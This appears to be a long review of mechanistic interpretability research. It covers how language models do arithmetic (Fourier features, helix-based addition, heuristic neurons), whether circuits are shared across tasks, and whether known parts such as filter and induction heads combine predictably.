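Llama 3 8B uses the same three attention heads for all four arithmetic operators. One copies the first number to the equals sign, another copies the operator, and the third copies the second number. Addition, subtraction and division each need only three further heads for high faithfulness, while multiplication needs 17. The three shared heads are building blocks, at least within arithmetic, but they only copy the inputs and do not calculate anything.

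The rules also leave part of the calculation unexplained. A neuron that fires when the answer is between 150 and 180 must respond to the difference between two numbers, so either its own input weights or an earlier part of the model has to combine them. How easy this is depends on how the model represents numbers.

### Numbers as waves

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found that models represent numbers partly through Fourier features, which are directions along which the model's activity rises and falls at regular intervals as the number increases. A wave with a period of 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and a wave with a period of 10 tracks the last digit. Waves with very long periods give the number's approximate size.

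Their main model was GPT-2 XL, which they had trained further on addition with numbers up to 260 until it reached 99.7% accuracy. For "Put together 15 and 93", some components favoured every even number, some favoured numbers with the right remainder for 5 or 10, and others favoured anything near 108. A simplified version of the sum gives each wave the same height:

score of candidate n = the sum of cos(2π(n − 108)/T) over the periods T

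With periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, the score is 4.00 for 108, 1.12 for 109 and −0.05 for 113. But 118 scores 3.81, because only the longest wave distinguishes it from 108, so we would expect mistakes to be off by 10 quite often. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-J four solved examples and a new sum, 93% of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10. A set of rules about last digits would produce the same errors, so these errors are not evidence for waves over rules.

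Zhou and colleagues also removed the slow or fast waves from the outputs of GPT-2 XL's components and measured accuracy:

| Waves removed | From MLP blocks | From attention | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (approximate size) | 35.9% | 99.1% | 5.9% |
| Fast (remainders) | 98.1% | 78.4% | 27.1% |

They concluded that MLP blocks mainly estimate the answer's size and attention mainly determines its remainders. The last column suggests that the MLP blocks also help determine the remainders, since removing the fast waves from both MLP blocks and attention did far more damage than removing them from attention alone.

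The waves come from training on ordinary text. GPT-2 Small reached only 54% accuracy when Zhou and colleagues trained it from scratch on addition, but 100% when they started it with an already trained model's number vectors and kept those vectors fixed. This is good evidence that the representation is useful beyond the text the model learned it from, which makes it a better candidate for a building block than any single arithmetic neuron.

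### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a complete method built on these waves. They studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They describe each number a with nine values, which are a itself and its position on four circles:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

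A circle combined with a steadily increasing line makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. To test whether GPT-J uses a helix, the researchers replaced the model's activity at the first number with a nine-value helix approximation. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activity and 6.13 for a standard nine-dimensional summary.

Adding numbers on a circle means adding their angles. Take 36 + 59 on the circle with period 10. 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of numbers ending in 5. The circle with period 100 gives 342 degrees, the position of 95. Using several circles may protect against errors. When Kantamneni and Tegmark simulated addition along the straight line that best fits GPT-J's numbers, accuracy for answers below 100 was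 under 20%, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the end of the prompt. MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for the sum, and later blocks convert that helix into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the rotation itself. They suspect that the MLP blocks use identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but their evidence covers only the representations before and after this step.

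The helix approximation also worked well for subtraction, having almost the same effect as the real activity when GPT-J subtracted 23 (7.05 and 7.45). The approximation did worse than the standard summary on whole-number division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so these tasks probably use information that the helix leaves out.

### Approximate size and last digit in parallel

Anthropic researchers found a similar split in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model than GPT-J. Their attribution graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths. One estimates the size of the answer, and the other computes its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. The paths meet near the output. The estimate can be rough because any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. For example, if the first path narrowed the answer to between 88 and 97, only 95 would fit.

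Some of the last-digit features also activate in text that contains no written sum. One helps predict the year in a journal citation, which the model can work out from the volume number and the year the journal began. The model uses features like this whenever it needs the same small calculation, so they are more like general building blocks than parts of a circuit for prompts with a plus sign.

### Whether the accounts conflict

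Much of the disagreement is about the level of description. If a neuron fires when a number leaves remainder 2 on division by 5, Nikankin and colleagues would describe it as following a rule, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it in terms of a wave with period 5. A neuron that fires for answers between 150 and 180 can be responding to a slow wave near its peak. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the size path resembles the slow waves and range rules, and the last-digit path resembles the fast waves and remainder rules.

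Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this connection in GPT-J. They selected about 1% of its neurons, which were enough to solve 80% of the problems when the rest were set to their averages. They replaced the input to each selected neuron with a formula made from linear terms and waves with the helix's periods. The model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. So the helix describes much of the input that determines when these neurons fire, which is what the rules describe.

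The main question is whether the model first constructs one representation of the sum and then reads the answer from it. If it does, the later neurons depend on a shared intermediate result, and it is misleading to describe them as a collection of independent rules. The evidence for such a representation is good in GPT-J, where the helix for the sum accounts for much of the effect of the activity at the end of the prompt. The evidence is weaker in Llama 3.1 8B. Kantamneni and Tegmark think that model probably uses additional methods, and note that Nikankin and colleagues found neurons in Llama 3 8B with patterns unlike those in GPT-J. One method may therefore describe GPT-J fairly well but only partly explain a model that is better at arithmetic.

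It is also unclear how the model computes the last digit. A feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" looks like an entry in a memorised addition table, while rotation would treat every pair of digits the same way. Either method gives a last digit of 5. The attribution graph identifies the feature but does not show whether earlier layers use rotation to detect the pair.

The teams also disagree about attention. Zhou and colleagues give it the main role in finding remainders, whereas the other two teams find that it mostly moves numbers and MLP blocks combine them. Kantamneni and Tegmark's results suggest a partial explanation. In GPT-J, five of the 20 most important heads act late and copy the finished sum to the output, so a head can write a strong remainder signal that MLP blocks calculated. GPT-2 XL may also differ because of its extra training on addition.

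### The same problem in symbols, words and code

If a model has one way to add, it should use much the same parts however someone phrases the problem. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this by giving three Llama 3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. Accuracy varied greatly with the format. The 8-billion-parameter model got 97% of multiplications right in Python, 75% in symbols and 65% in word problems.

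They ranked the neurons separately for each format and kept those near the top in all three. These shared neurons were enough for nearly full faithfulness on addition and subtraction, as long as attention and the earlier layers worked normally. Removing the shared neurons did far more damage than removing random ones.

Naganna and colleagues then looked at problems that the model solved in one format but not in another. They copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication, while copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none. They concluded that the model uses the same circuit for the different formats, but in different states of activity.

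That conclusion goes somewhat further than the experiment supports. The copied neurons are in the later layers at the end of the prompt, where the answer is already forming, so the patch may only transfer a finished answer. The experiment shows that both formats can produce an answer through the same neurons, but not that both calculate it in the same way. The neurons' rules were also only partly stable across formats. On average, 30.6% of the shared neurons matched exactly the same kinds of rule in all three formats, although the overlap between the kinds of rule in any two formats was 0.75.

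Writing the numbers themselves as words changes more. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compares "44 + 22 =" with its equivalents in English, Spanish and Italian words, using 13 models from six families. The study defines each circuit as the 1% of MLP neurons with the largest estimated effect at the end of the prompt.

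| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the numeral circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

An overlap of 0.145 means that the numeral and English circuits share about a quarter of their neurons, and 0.069 means about an eighth. Random circuits of this size would share about one neuron in a hundred. Some of the difference may come from the output, since a model that answers in words has to start with a different token, such as "sixty" instead of "66". *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) reports that circuits for numerals and spelled-out numbers overlap heavily, and that arithmetic circuits are largely separate from language circuits. Its circuits are larger, so the figures are not directly comparable.

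De Varda and colleagues' more useful result is that models whose English and numeral circuits overlapped more were also more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 in Spanish and 0.47 in Italian, where it was not statistically significant. The study covered only 13 models of very different sizes, so these correlations could arise because more capable models have both higher overlap and higher accuracy.

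The results for individual problems avoid this difficulty because they compare problems within one model. When a model made little use of its numeral circuit on a problem written in words, it almost always got the answer wrong. When it used the circuit heavily, it was more likely to be right but still often failed. Patching the circuit's real activity instead of estimating its effect gave similar results. But in Llama 3.1 8B, uncertainty about the next token predicted errors about as well as circuit use did in English, and better in Spanish and Italian, so a researcher who only wanted to know when to distrust an answer would not need the circuit.

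### What is shared and which numbers it covers

The calculation is spread over thousands of neurons, but many of them are used for more than one operator or format. Listing the neurons and their rules takes 3,200 entries for one operator, whereas the nine values of the helix summarise much of the input to such neurons in GPT-J and apply to both addition and subtraction. Studying the common representation therefore looks more productive than labelling neurons one by one, although it still does not explain the central step of adding.

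The evidence covers small numbers:

| Study | Numbers | Main models |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | 0 to 300, four operators | 6 to 70 billion parameters |
| Zhou and colleagues | 0 to 260, addition | GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | 0 to 99, mainly addition | 6 to 8 billion |
| Naganna and colleagues | Answers up to 999, four operators | 1 to 8 billion |
| de Varda and colleagues | Two or three numbers of two or three digits, addition and subtraction | 0.6 to 32 billion |

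Even within this range, a result from one set of addition problems may not hold for another. GPT-J solved 80.5% of Kantamneni and Tegmark's problems but only 23% of Nikankin and colleagues', which used larger numbers and a plainer prompt. GPT-J's representation of numbers also changes abruptly at 100, so a helix fitted to two-digit numbers may not describe three-digit ones.

Most of the detailed accounts also depend on each number being a single token. Gemma 2 9B splits numbers into digits, so it must either combine the digits into a number or add digit by digit. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that such models might use a method closer to the one people learn at school.

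## Do different tasks use the same parts?

The name and colour tasks share most of their attention heads, and any two arithmetic operators share about 70% of their important neurons, but the tasks in each comparison are similar. The leverage argument needs sharing between tasks that have little in common, such as adding numbers and answering a science question. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tests for this kind of sharing using six tasks in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were two-digit addition, logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and an easy and a hard set of multiple-choice science questions.

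### Measuring reuse and specificity

For each of 1,000 examples of a task, Li and Subramani ranked a model's parts by their effect on the answer and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the parts that appear in at least half of these circuits. Patching every part separately would have taken too long, so they estimated the effects, mainly using edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). This method multiplies the change in a part's activity between the normal prompt and an altered one by a gradient, which measures how strongly the answer's probability responds to that part.

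They did this once with components, of which the models have 234 to 1,188, and once with individual MLP neurons, of which they have 229,376 to 350,208. Two new measures describe the results:

reuse = average over examples of (parts also in the task's circuit / all parts in the example's circuit)

specificity gap = accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by removing another task's circuit

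As with the arithmetic operators, the overlap between two circuits is the number of parts they share divided by the number of parts in at least one of them (the Jaccard overlap).

In an invented example, the addition circuit consists of MLP blocks M1, M2 and M3 and head H1, and the name circuit consists of the same blocks and head H2. The circuits share three of their five distinct parts, an overlap of 0.6. Three addition problems each use four parts. All four belong to the addition circuit in two of the problems, and three do in the other, so reuse is 11/12, or 92%. Accuracy on addition falls by 60 points without the addition circuit and by 55 without the name circuit, so the specificity gap is 5 points. The addition circuit is therefore consistent across problems and important for accuracy, but we would learn little about addition in particular from it.

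### Components recur but are not specific

The real component circuits looked much like this. Median reuse was 88.6%, and circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit did.

Most of the sharing comes from MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 26 of them, and a circuit with 10% of the model's components contains about 24 components. MLP blocks made up 93.5% of the components in these circuits, and 98.5% in the instruction-tuned version. Some circuits for logic and for indirect object identification were identical.

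The specificity test had little chance of finding a difference. In Llama 3.2 3B, the addition circuit contained all 28 MLP blocks, so removing it left only attention heads, and a model in that state could do hardly any task. Li and Subramani repeated the test with average activity in place of zeros, and the gap was still only 1.6 points. However, a model whose MLP blocks all output averages is also badly damaged. The result supports the claim that whole components are too coarse a unit more strongly than the claim that addition and science questions use the same procedure.

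High reuse is also weak evidence that the parts perform the task. Li and Subramani tracked the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model through training. Under a stricter threshold that counted only parts found in at least 95% of examples, reuse was 44–67% during the first 32 billion training tokens and then declined. Yet for most of training, the model answered the addition and multiple-choice questions at about chance level. The same parts can evidently rank highly on nearly every example before the model performs the task well.

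Li and Subramani split each pair of circuits into the parts that both contain and the parts that only one contains, using only parts found in every example. Of the six tasks, only addition had unique parts that mattered mainly to that task. Removing them eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition but only 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, removing the shared parts did the most damage, and removing the parts unique to a task hurt other tasks about as much as that task, or more.

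These parts probably include MLP blocks, at least in the Llama models, where the addition circuit contains every MLP block and the circuits for the other tasks leave several out. This fits the studies of arithmetic, in which attention heads fetched the numbers and MLP blocks computed the answer.

### Neurons are specific but rarely recur

Neuron circuits gave nearly the opposite result, with a specificity gap of 29.4 points but median reuse of only 3.9%. Most of the neurons that mattered in one example did not belong to the task's circuit, because they appeared in fewer than half of the examples. Neuron reuse stayed far below component reuse at every circuit size from 1% to 30% of the model.

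If a model adds using a bag of heuristics, we would expect little reuse of neurons across addition problems, since each rule applies to only some of them. Two sums can therefore depend on different neurons even if the model solves both in the same way.

The indirect object task shows another way neurons can fail to recur. Removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani found the same in Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder features. Removing the 256 features that recurred across examples did no harm, but removing each example's own top features greatly reduced the probability of the right name. They concluded that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that identify "Mary" or "John" change with the names. A circuit built from recurring components can therefore leave out the ones that determine the answer.

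In Gemma 2 2B, average reuse was higher for features (17.3%) than for neurons (9.4%) but still low, and the two were about equally specific. Most of the improvement came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% with neurons to 41% with features. That would make sense if the model represents quantities in a form that is common to many sums but spread over different neurons. The feature circuits were also about a tenth of the size, averaging 226 features against 2,242 neurons.

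Even with a gap of 29.4 points, removing one task's neuron circuit can lower accuracy on other tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, the multiple-choice tasks lost 55–72% of their accuracy without their own neurons, but those tasks and addition also lost 26–31% without another task's neurons.

### What all six tasks share in one model

In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 of the 700 components belonged to all six circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. Li and Subramani examined the heads by measuring where they attend from the last token of the prompt:

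| Head | Opening marker | Body of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 10 | 76% | 10% |
| Layer 9, head 21 | 42% | 39% |
| Layer 15, head 18 | 14% | 74% |

The head in layer 4 uses the opening marker as an attention sink. The head in layer 15 attends to whatever the task is about, with 34% of its attention on the digits in addition and 47% on the names in the name task. When the head in layer 9 attends to the prompt, it attends most to the labels of the answer options in multiple-choice questions.

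This is preliminary evidence of general-purpose mechanisms. It comes from 16 prompts per task and shows where the heads attend but not what they write. Li and Subramani did not analyse the 14 MLP blocks.

### Different methods find different circuits

Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with relevance patching (RelP), which calculates the gradient using different rules. The main contrast held, with a specificity gap of 5.4 points for components and 26.8 for neurons. But for the same task in the same model, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap of only 0.23, much less than the 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

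A researcher who compared an addition circuit from one study with a science-question circuit from another therefore could not tell how much of the difference came from the tasks. This adds to the problem of non-unique circuits for the name task, where even a new random start changed the result. Neuron circuits, by contrast, depend slightly more on the task than on the method. The two methods' neuron circuits for one task overlapped by 0.16, while the average overlap across different tasks never exceeded 0.12 in any model.

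Li and Subramani also apply their result to earlier reports of sharing, including the finding that the name and colour tasks have 78% of their attention heads in common. They argue that such figures cannot distinguish a shared algorithm from parts that every task needs. This is a fair criticism of the percentage, but the widely shared MLP blocks cannot explain the overlap, because the study that reported it counted only attention heads. That study also tested the shared mechanism by intervening on it.

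### Counting connections

Two circuits can contain the same parts but connect them differently. In the invented example, information for addition might pass from M1 to M2, then to H1 and M3, while information for the name task passes from M1 to H2, then to M2 and M3. The circuits still share three of their five parts, so their node overlap is 0.6, but they share none of their six connections, so their edge overlap is 0.

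Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared circuits of connections for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks test the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject or turning the invented word "trult" into "trults". The other five test what people do with language, such as recalling a capital city or tracking which object is in which box. Some neuroscientists argue that separate regions of the human brain handle these two kinds of ability, and they tested whether language models have a similar separation.

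For each task, Hanna and colleagues took the smallest set of top-ranked connections that preserved 85% of the model's performance. The median overlap between two tasks was only 0.11. Pairs of grammar and word-form tasks overlapped slightly more, at 0.15, but not enough to suggest that they all share one region. Obviously similar tasks overlapped more, with 0.43 between naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, and an average of 0.27 among the name, colour and box tasks.

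Every circuit nevertheless included every MLP block, and most of the connections common to all circuits ran from one MLP block to another. Hanna and colleagues call this an "MLP backbone". It runs through the whole depth of the model, not just the early layers that prepare the input. Excluding the backbone lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

Differences in circuit size also limit these overlap figures. The verb-agreement circuit contained 0.71% of the connections on average and the colour circuit 3.00%, so their overlap could not exceed 0.24 even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one.

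### Testing one task's circuit on another task

Overlap counts every shared connection equally, so Hanna and colleagues also measured cross-task faithfulness, which is how well the circuit for one task can perform another. They ran the second task's normal prompts through the model but gave every connection outside the first task's circuit its activity from an altered prompt. Suppose the full model's logit for the right answer minus its logit for the wrong answer is 4 on the normal prompt and −4 on the altered one. If the difference is −2 when only the first task's circuit receives normal activity, the score is (−2 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 0.25.

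This measure did separate the two kinds of task. The median was 0.11 between two tasks about form and 0.14 between two tasks about use, compared with 0.01 and 0.05 between tasks of different kinds. Clustering the tasks by these scores put the form tasks in a group of their own, and the grouping was clearer with circuits of components or neurons. Still, circuits within a group are not interchangeable, since a median of 0.11 means that the circuit for one grammar task typically recovers about a tenth of the model's performance on another.

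*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* applies the same test to more closely controlled tasks. In some prompts, the model has to calculate an expression such as "2 * 1 + 3", written in numerals or in words. In others, it only has to convert the same expressions between numerals and words. If the circuit depended mainly on the input, calculating an expression and converting it should use similar circuits. The table shows how well circuits made of the top 2.5% of connections in Qwen3-8B performed each task.

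| Circuit found for | Calculating numerals | Calculating words | Spelling out | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating numerals | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Calculating words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 |

The circuit for arithmetic written in words works as well on numerals as the numeral circuit does, but neither helps with verb agreement. Across all ten tasks, the circuits mostly group by the ability a task requires, with arithmetic separate from language. The same broad separation appears with larger circuits and with circuits of variable size.

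The separation is incomplete, however. The spelling-out circuit scored 0.48 on calculation, 80% of the numeral circuit's score, although spelling out needs no arithmetic. The researchers suspect that the fixed circuit size gave this easy task unnecessary connections, and the transfer weakened when they kept only as many connections as each task needed. The groupings also agreed only moderately between models.

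The hardest test of whether tasks use separate circuits compared two tasks that both require the model to work out how elements group together. One asks which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first, and the other asks for the main word of the smallest phrase in a short sentence. In Qwen3-8B, the arithmetic task's circuit scored 0.14 on the sentence task, and the sentence task's circuit scored 0.18 on the arithmetic task. The verb-agreement circuit scored higher on the arithmetic task, at 0.31. These results give no sign of a shared component for parsing, though models may also calculate short expressions without parsing them as people do.

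### Shared judging parts with different connections

Developers often use language models to grade text, and the grades can depend on the format the model answers in. For example, Gemma 3 12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in five models on five tasks, including judging grammar, sentence similarity and response quality.

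In Gemma 3 12B, the circuits for any two judging tasks shared about half or more of their components. The overlap in components was well above the overlap in connections at every circuit size, so different judgements used many of the same components but connected them in partly different ways. In two larger models, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma 3 27B, the connections overlapped even less, but the components were still largely the same.

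Feldhus and colleagues compared a rating prompt with a yes-or-no prompt on the same examples. They propose that the parts common to both prompts make the judgement and that the other parts convert it into a rating or a yes-or-no answer. For grammar in Gemma 3 12B, only three of 17 attention heads were common to both formats. So most of the heads can differ even when the model is judging the same sentence.

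If the parts that judging tasks share serve only judging, removing them should do little harm to other tasks. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing them lowered the score on a test of clinical knowledge from 78% to 48%, but removing random parts of the same number and type lowered it to 20%. In Gemma 3 12B, removing the shared parts lowered the score from 79% to 18%, while removing random ones lowered it to 56%. The shared parts are thus fairly specialised in Qwen, but in Gemma they also matter for recalling facts.

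To test whether the shared parts carry the judgement, Feldhus and colleagues copied the activity of those parts from a prompt that had received a high rating into a yes-or-no prompt with a negative answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the answer became positive in at least 99% of cases on four of the five tasks. But in 16 of the 24 combinations of model and task they tested, the answer changed in fewer than half the cases. They attribute these failures mainly to the parts that produce the answer, but acknowledge that the activity itself may be specific to the rating format. Outside Qwen2.5-7B, the evidence for shared parts is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a shared judgement.

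### Why the counts differ

An MLP block counts as shared if two tasks depend on any of its neurons, even different ones. A connection counts as shared only if the link between the same two parts matters in both tasks. Comparing neurons is stricter still, because each neuron may respond to only some of a task's examples. Two tasks can therefore share many components but few connections or neurons.

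The raw figures also exaggerate the contrast. If two circuits each contain a random share p of all the units, their expected overlap is about p/(2 − p). That is 0.05 for circuits with 10% of the units and 0.01 for circuits with 2%, roughly the size of the connection circuits.

| Unit | Overlap between tasks | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Components (Li and Subramani) | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| Connections (Hanna and colleagues) | 0.11 | 0.01 |
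| Neurons, addition and other tasks in Gemma 2 2B (Li and Subramani) | 0.008 | 0.003 |

By this standard, components and connections both overlap about ten times as much as chance would predict. The overlap between unrelated tasks is well above zero at both levels. In the neuron row, the addition circuit has 851 neurons and shares about 25 of them with another task's circuit, compared with about nine expected by chance.

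Unlike Li and Subramani, Hanna and colleagues found low overlap except between closely related tasks, although they also built circuits from whole components. Their circuits contained about a quarter of each model. In Llama 3 8B, that would be about 264 components, of which at most 32 could be MLP blocks. A common set of MLP blocks would therefore raise the overlap much less than in Li and Subramani's small Gemma circuits. This cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Li and Subramani's circuits for Llama 3.2 3B still overlapped by about half when they contained 30% of the components, most of them attention heads. The studies also differ in their tasks and in how they set the size of a circuit, and neither isolates the cause of the disagreement.

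### Reuse as the thing to study

A low specificity gap is a failure only if circuits should be distinct. Li and Subramani suggest that training may instead favour operations that serve many behaviours, such as retrieving earlier text and binding attributes to entities, and that this reuse may help models generalise. If so, the shared core is worth studying in its own right.

This is close to the leverage argument, but the shared core is an awkward target. Each MLP block in Llama 3.2 3B has 8,192 neurons, so the 14 shared blocks contain about 115,000. The neuron results suggest that different tasks mostly depend on different neurons, so a researcher trying to explain the core would first have to establish which operations inside those blocks are common to the tasks. The three heads are easier to start with, and the head in layer 15 offers a clear test. If it fetches relevant words in the same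 way for every task, patching its output from one prompt into another should transfer the corresponding number, name or truth value in each task.

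## Can a new task be explained from parts already known?

The leverage argument depends on tasks sharing parts and on those parts combining in ways researchers can predict. If every combination needs its own investigation, knowing the parts makes the next task circuit easier to read, but researchers still have to find it. Merullo and colleagues set out to test both claims with the name and colour tasks.

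The most demanding test is to predict how a model does a new task before measuring it. Suppose a researcher knows which heads pick out the fruit in a list. For the question "How many fruits are in this list?", they might predict that the same heads find the fruits and another part counts them. Removing those heads should then ruin the count. Finding the important heads first and labelling them afterwards is much easier, because with enough labels almost any circuit looks like a combination of known parts. The repair of the colour task passed the harder test for one piece of a circuit, because four heads from the name task had the expected effects.

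### Filter heads

Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, found heads of this kind in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. When a prompt gives a list and then asks for the fruit, a filter head at the last token attends to the fruit. To find out whether the head's query vector contains the criterion "is a fruit", they used three runs:

1. The model reads a list and a request for the fruit, and the researchers store the head's query vector at the last token.
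2. The model reads a different list, such as "peach, van, drum", and a request for the vehicle. The head attends to "van".
3. The model reads the second prompt again, but with the stored query vector. The head now attends to "peach".

The peach was not in the first list, so the stored vector must contain the criterion rather than a particular answer. Changing one head often did not change the model's answer, so the researchers searched for a group of heads that could. They found 79, less than 2% of the total. When they patched all 79, the model ranked the fruit above everything else in the list in 86% of cases.

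Sen Sharma and colleagues chose these heads using only kinds of object, so other criteria are a fair test of transfer. The score was 84% for people's professions, 58% for the countries of landmarks and 50% for people's nationalities, but only 4% for words that rhyme. This suggests that the heads compare meanings but not sounds.

Combining known parts into a new operation also had modest success. Adding the query vectors for two criteria, such as "fruit" and "vehicle", made the model pick an item that satisfied either one in 65% of cases.

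The prediction about counting did much worse. Sen Sharma and colleagues located the heads separately for each task, then restricted them so that they could bring only the opening marker to the last token. The table shows accuracy on questions the model normally answered correctly.

| Task | Without filter heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the matching item | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Pick the first match | 13.1% | 97.3% |
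| Pick the last match | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matches | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Say whether there is a match | 98.6% | 99.2% |

The model could mostly count matches without these heads, even though counting seems to require finding the matches first. The ablation affected only the last token, so the model might still filter at earlier tokens of the question. Heads found on the counting task also worked to some extent on the picking tasks. Sen Sharma and colleagues suspect that counting also uses circuits they have not identified.

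Even on the picking task, the mechanism changed when the question came before the list, and patching the query vectors had almost no effect. The model can instead check each item as it reads it and mark the matches. To test this, researchers replaced one item's activity with its activity from a prompt that asked for that item's category. The model then chose the marked item, whatever the current question asked for. Someone who had studied only prompts with the question at the end would have predicted the wrong mechanism here.

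### Familiar heads with unexpected roles

Simple induction heads have trouble when a token has had several different successors. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues built sequences by shuffling and repeating short chunks such as "b c a" and "c b a". After "c", the next token is "a" in the first chunk and "b" in the second. An induction head that attends equally to everything that followed "c" cannot predict which one comes next. But some induction heads in later layers learned, over the course of the sequence, to attend to successors from the right kind of chunk.

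Saanum and colleagues traced this ability to context-matching heads, whose output encodes whether the current chunk is the same as the previous one. Simple classifiers could decode this from several heads with over 90% accuracy. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of these heads attends to the previous token, so most researchers would label it a previous-token head. After this head was removed, the induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to successors, although the standard account predicts that it would no longer find them. However, it almost completely lost its preference for successors from the right chunk.

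The researchers suggest that a chain of such heads passes information forward from several tokens back. Removing all the context-matching heads sharply reduced the models' accuracy, while removing the same number of random heads reduced it much less. The known parts were a good starting point, because induction heads still chose what to copy. But someone relying on the label "previous-token head" would have wrongly predicted the effect of removing that head.

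The evidence from ordinary language is weaker. In a text that mentioned both San Antonio and San Francisco, one of the later induction heads attended more to the city that fitted the context, while an early one attended about equally to both. The same difference appeared on average over 32 prompts, but Saanum and colleagues did not ablate the heads on these prompts.

Labels can also mislead when researchers apply them to another model. Xu, who had searched three models for successor heads, also searched them for the types of head in the name circuit. The type whose removal did the most damage differed between models: previous-token heads in Pythia, inhibition heads in OLMo and name movers in OLMoE. In Pythia, removing the heads that looked like name movers raised accuracy by 7 percentage points. But removing them together with the inhibition heads made the model score the wrong name slightly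 higher on average, so the heads that looked like name movers did matter.

This comparison may be unreliable for two reasons. Xu identified these heads only by where they attend, as with the successor heads. Xu also reports that GPT-2 Small preferred the right name on only 57% of prompts, compared with 99.3% in Wang and colleagues' original study, although the prompts were very similar. Some difference in the set-up may therefore have affected the results.

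### Combining whole circuits

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, tried to combine entire circuits. They trained a small transformer with 58 million parameters to edit strings of symbols, then found the circuit for each of ten operations. Six of them work on a single string:

| Operation | Result for A B C D |
|---|---|
| Copy | A B C D |
| Echo | A B C D D |
| Repeat | A B C D A B C D |
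| Reverse | D C B A |
| Swap | D B C A |
| Shift | B C D A |

Most pairs of circuits had an overlap of 0.20 to 0.30. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42, but were worse than other circuits at performing each other's operations. A circuit's high score on another task could also be misleading. On swap prompts, the copy circuit's predictions scored 0.64 for similarity to the full model's (1 means identical), but only 0.01 at the positions where copying and swapping give different answers.

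Mondorf and colleagues then merged pairs of circuits by keeping every part in either one. The merged repeat and reverse circuits performed echo with 78% accuracy, though neither could do so alone. But echo is not a combination of the two, since repeating and then reversing A B C D gives D C B A D C B A. Likewise, merging swap and reverse produced some ability to shift, with 33% accuracy.

Merged circuits sometimes lost abilities too. The repeat circuit alone repeated strings with 86% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to zero when it was merged with the swap circuit. After seeing the results, Mondorf and colleagues suggested that merging moves the model's activity towards that of a different operation. The full model performs echo almost perfectly, so merging circuits might bring back that ability simply because it restores more of the model's parts, even if the two circuits do not combine in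 any meaningful way.

*CircuitTree* (2026) reports a more successful combination in a speech model. It merges 39 circuits, each found for a single speech sound, into one that transcribes syllables made of a consonant and a vowel. Neither the original circuits nor the merging method had been optimised for syllables. Earlier work had combined only a few circuits at a time. However, recognising two sounds in a row is a fairly direct extension of recognising each one, and the result may not carry over to tasks where one step uses the output of another.

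### Adding operations as vectors

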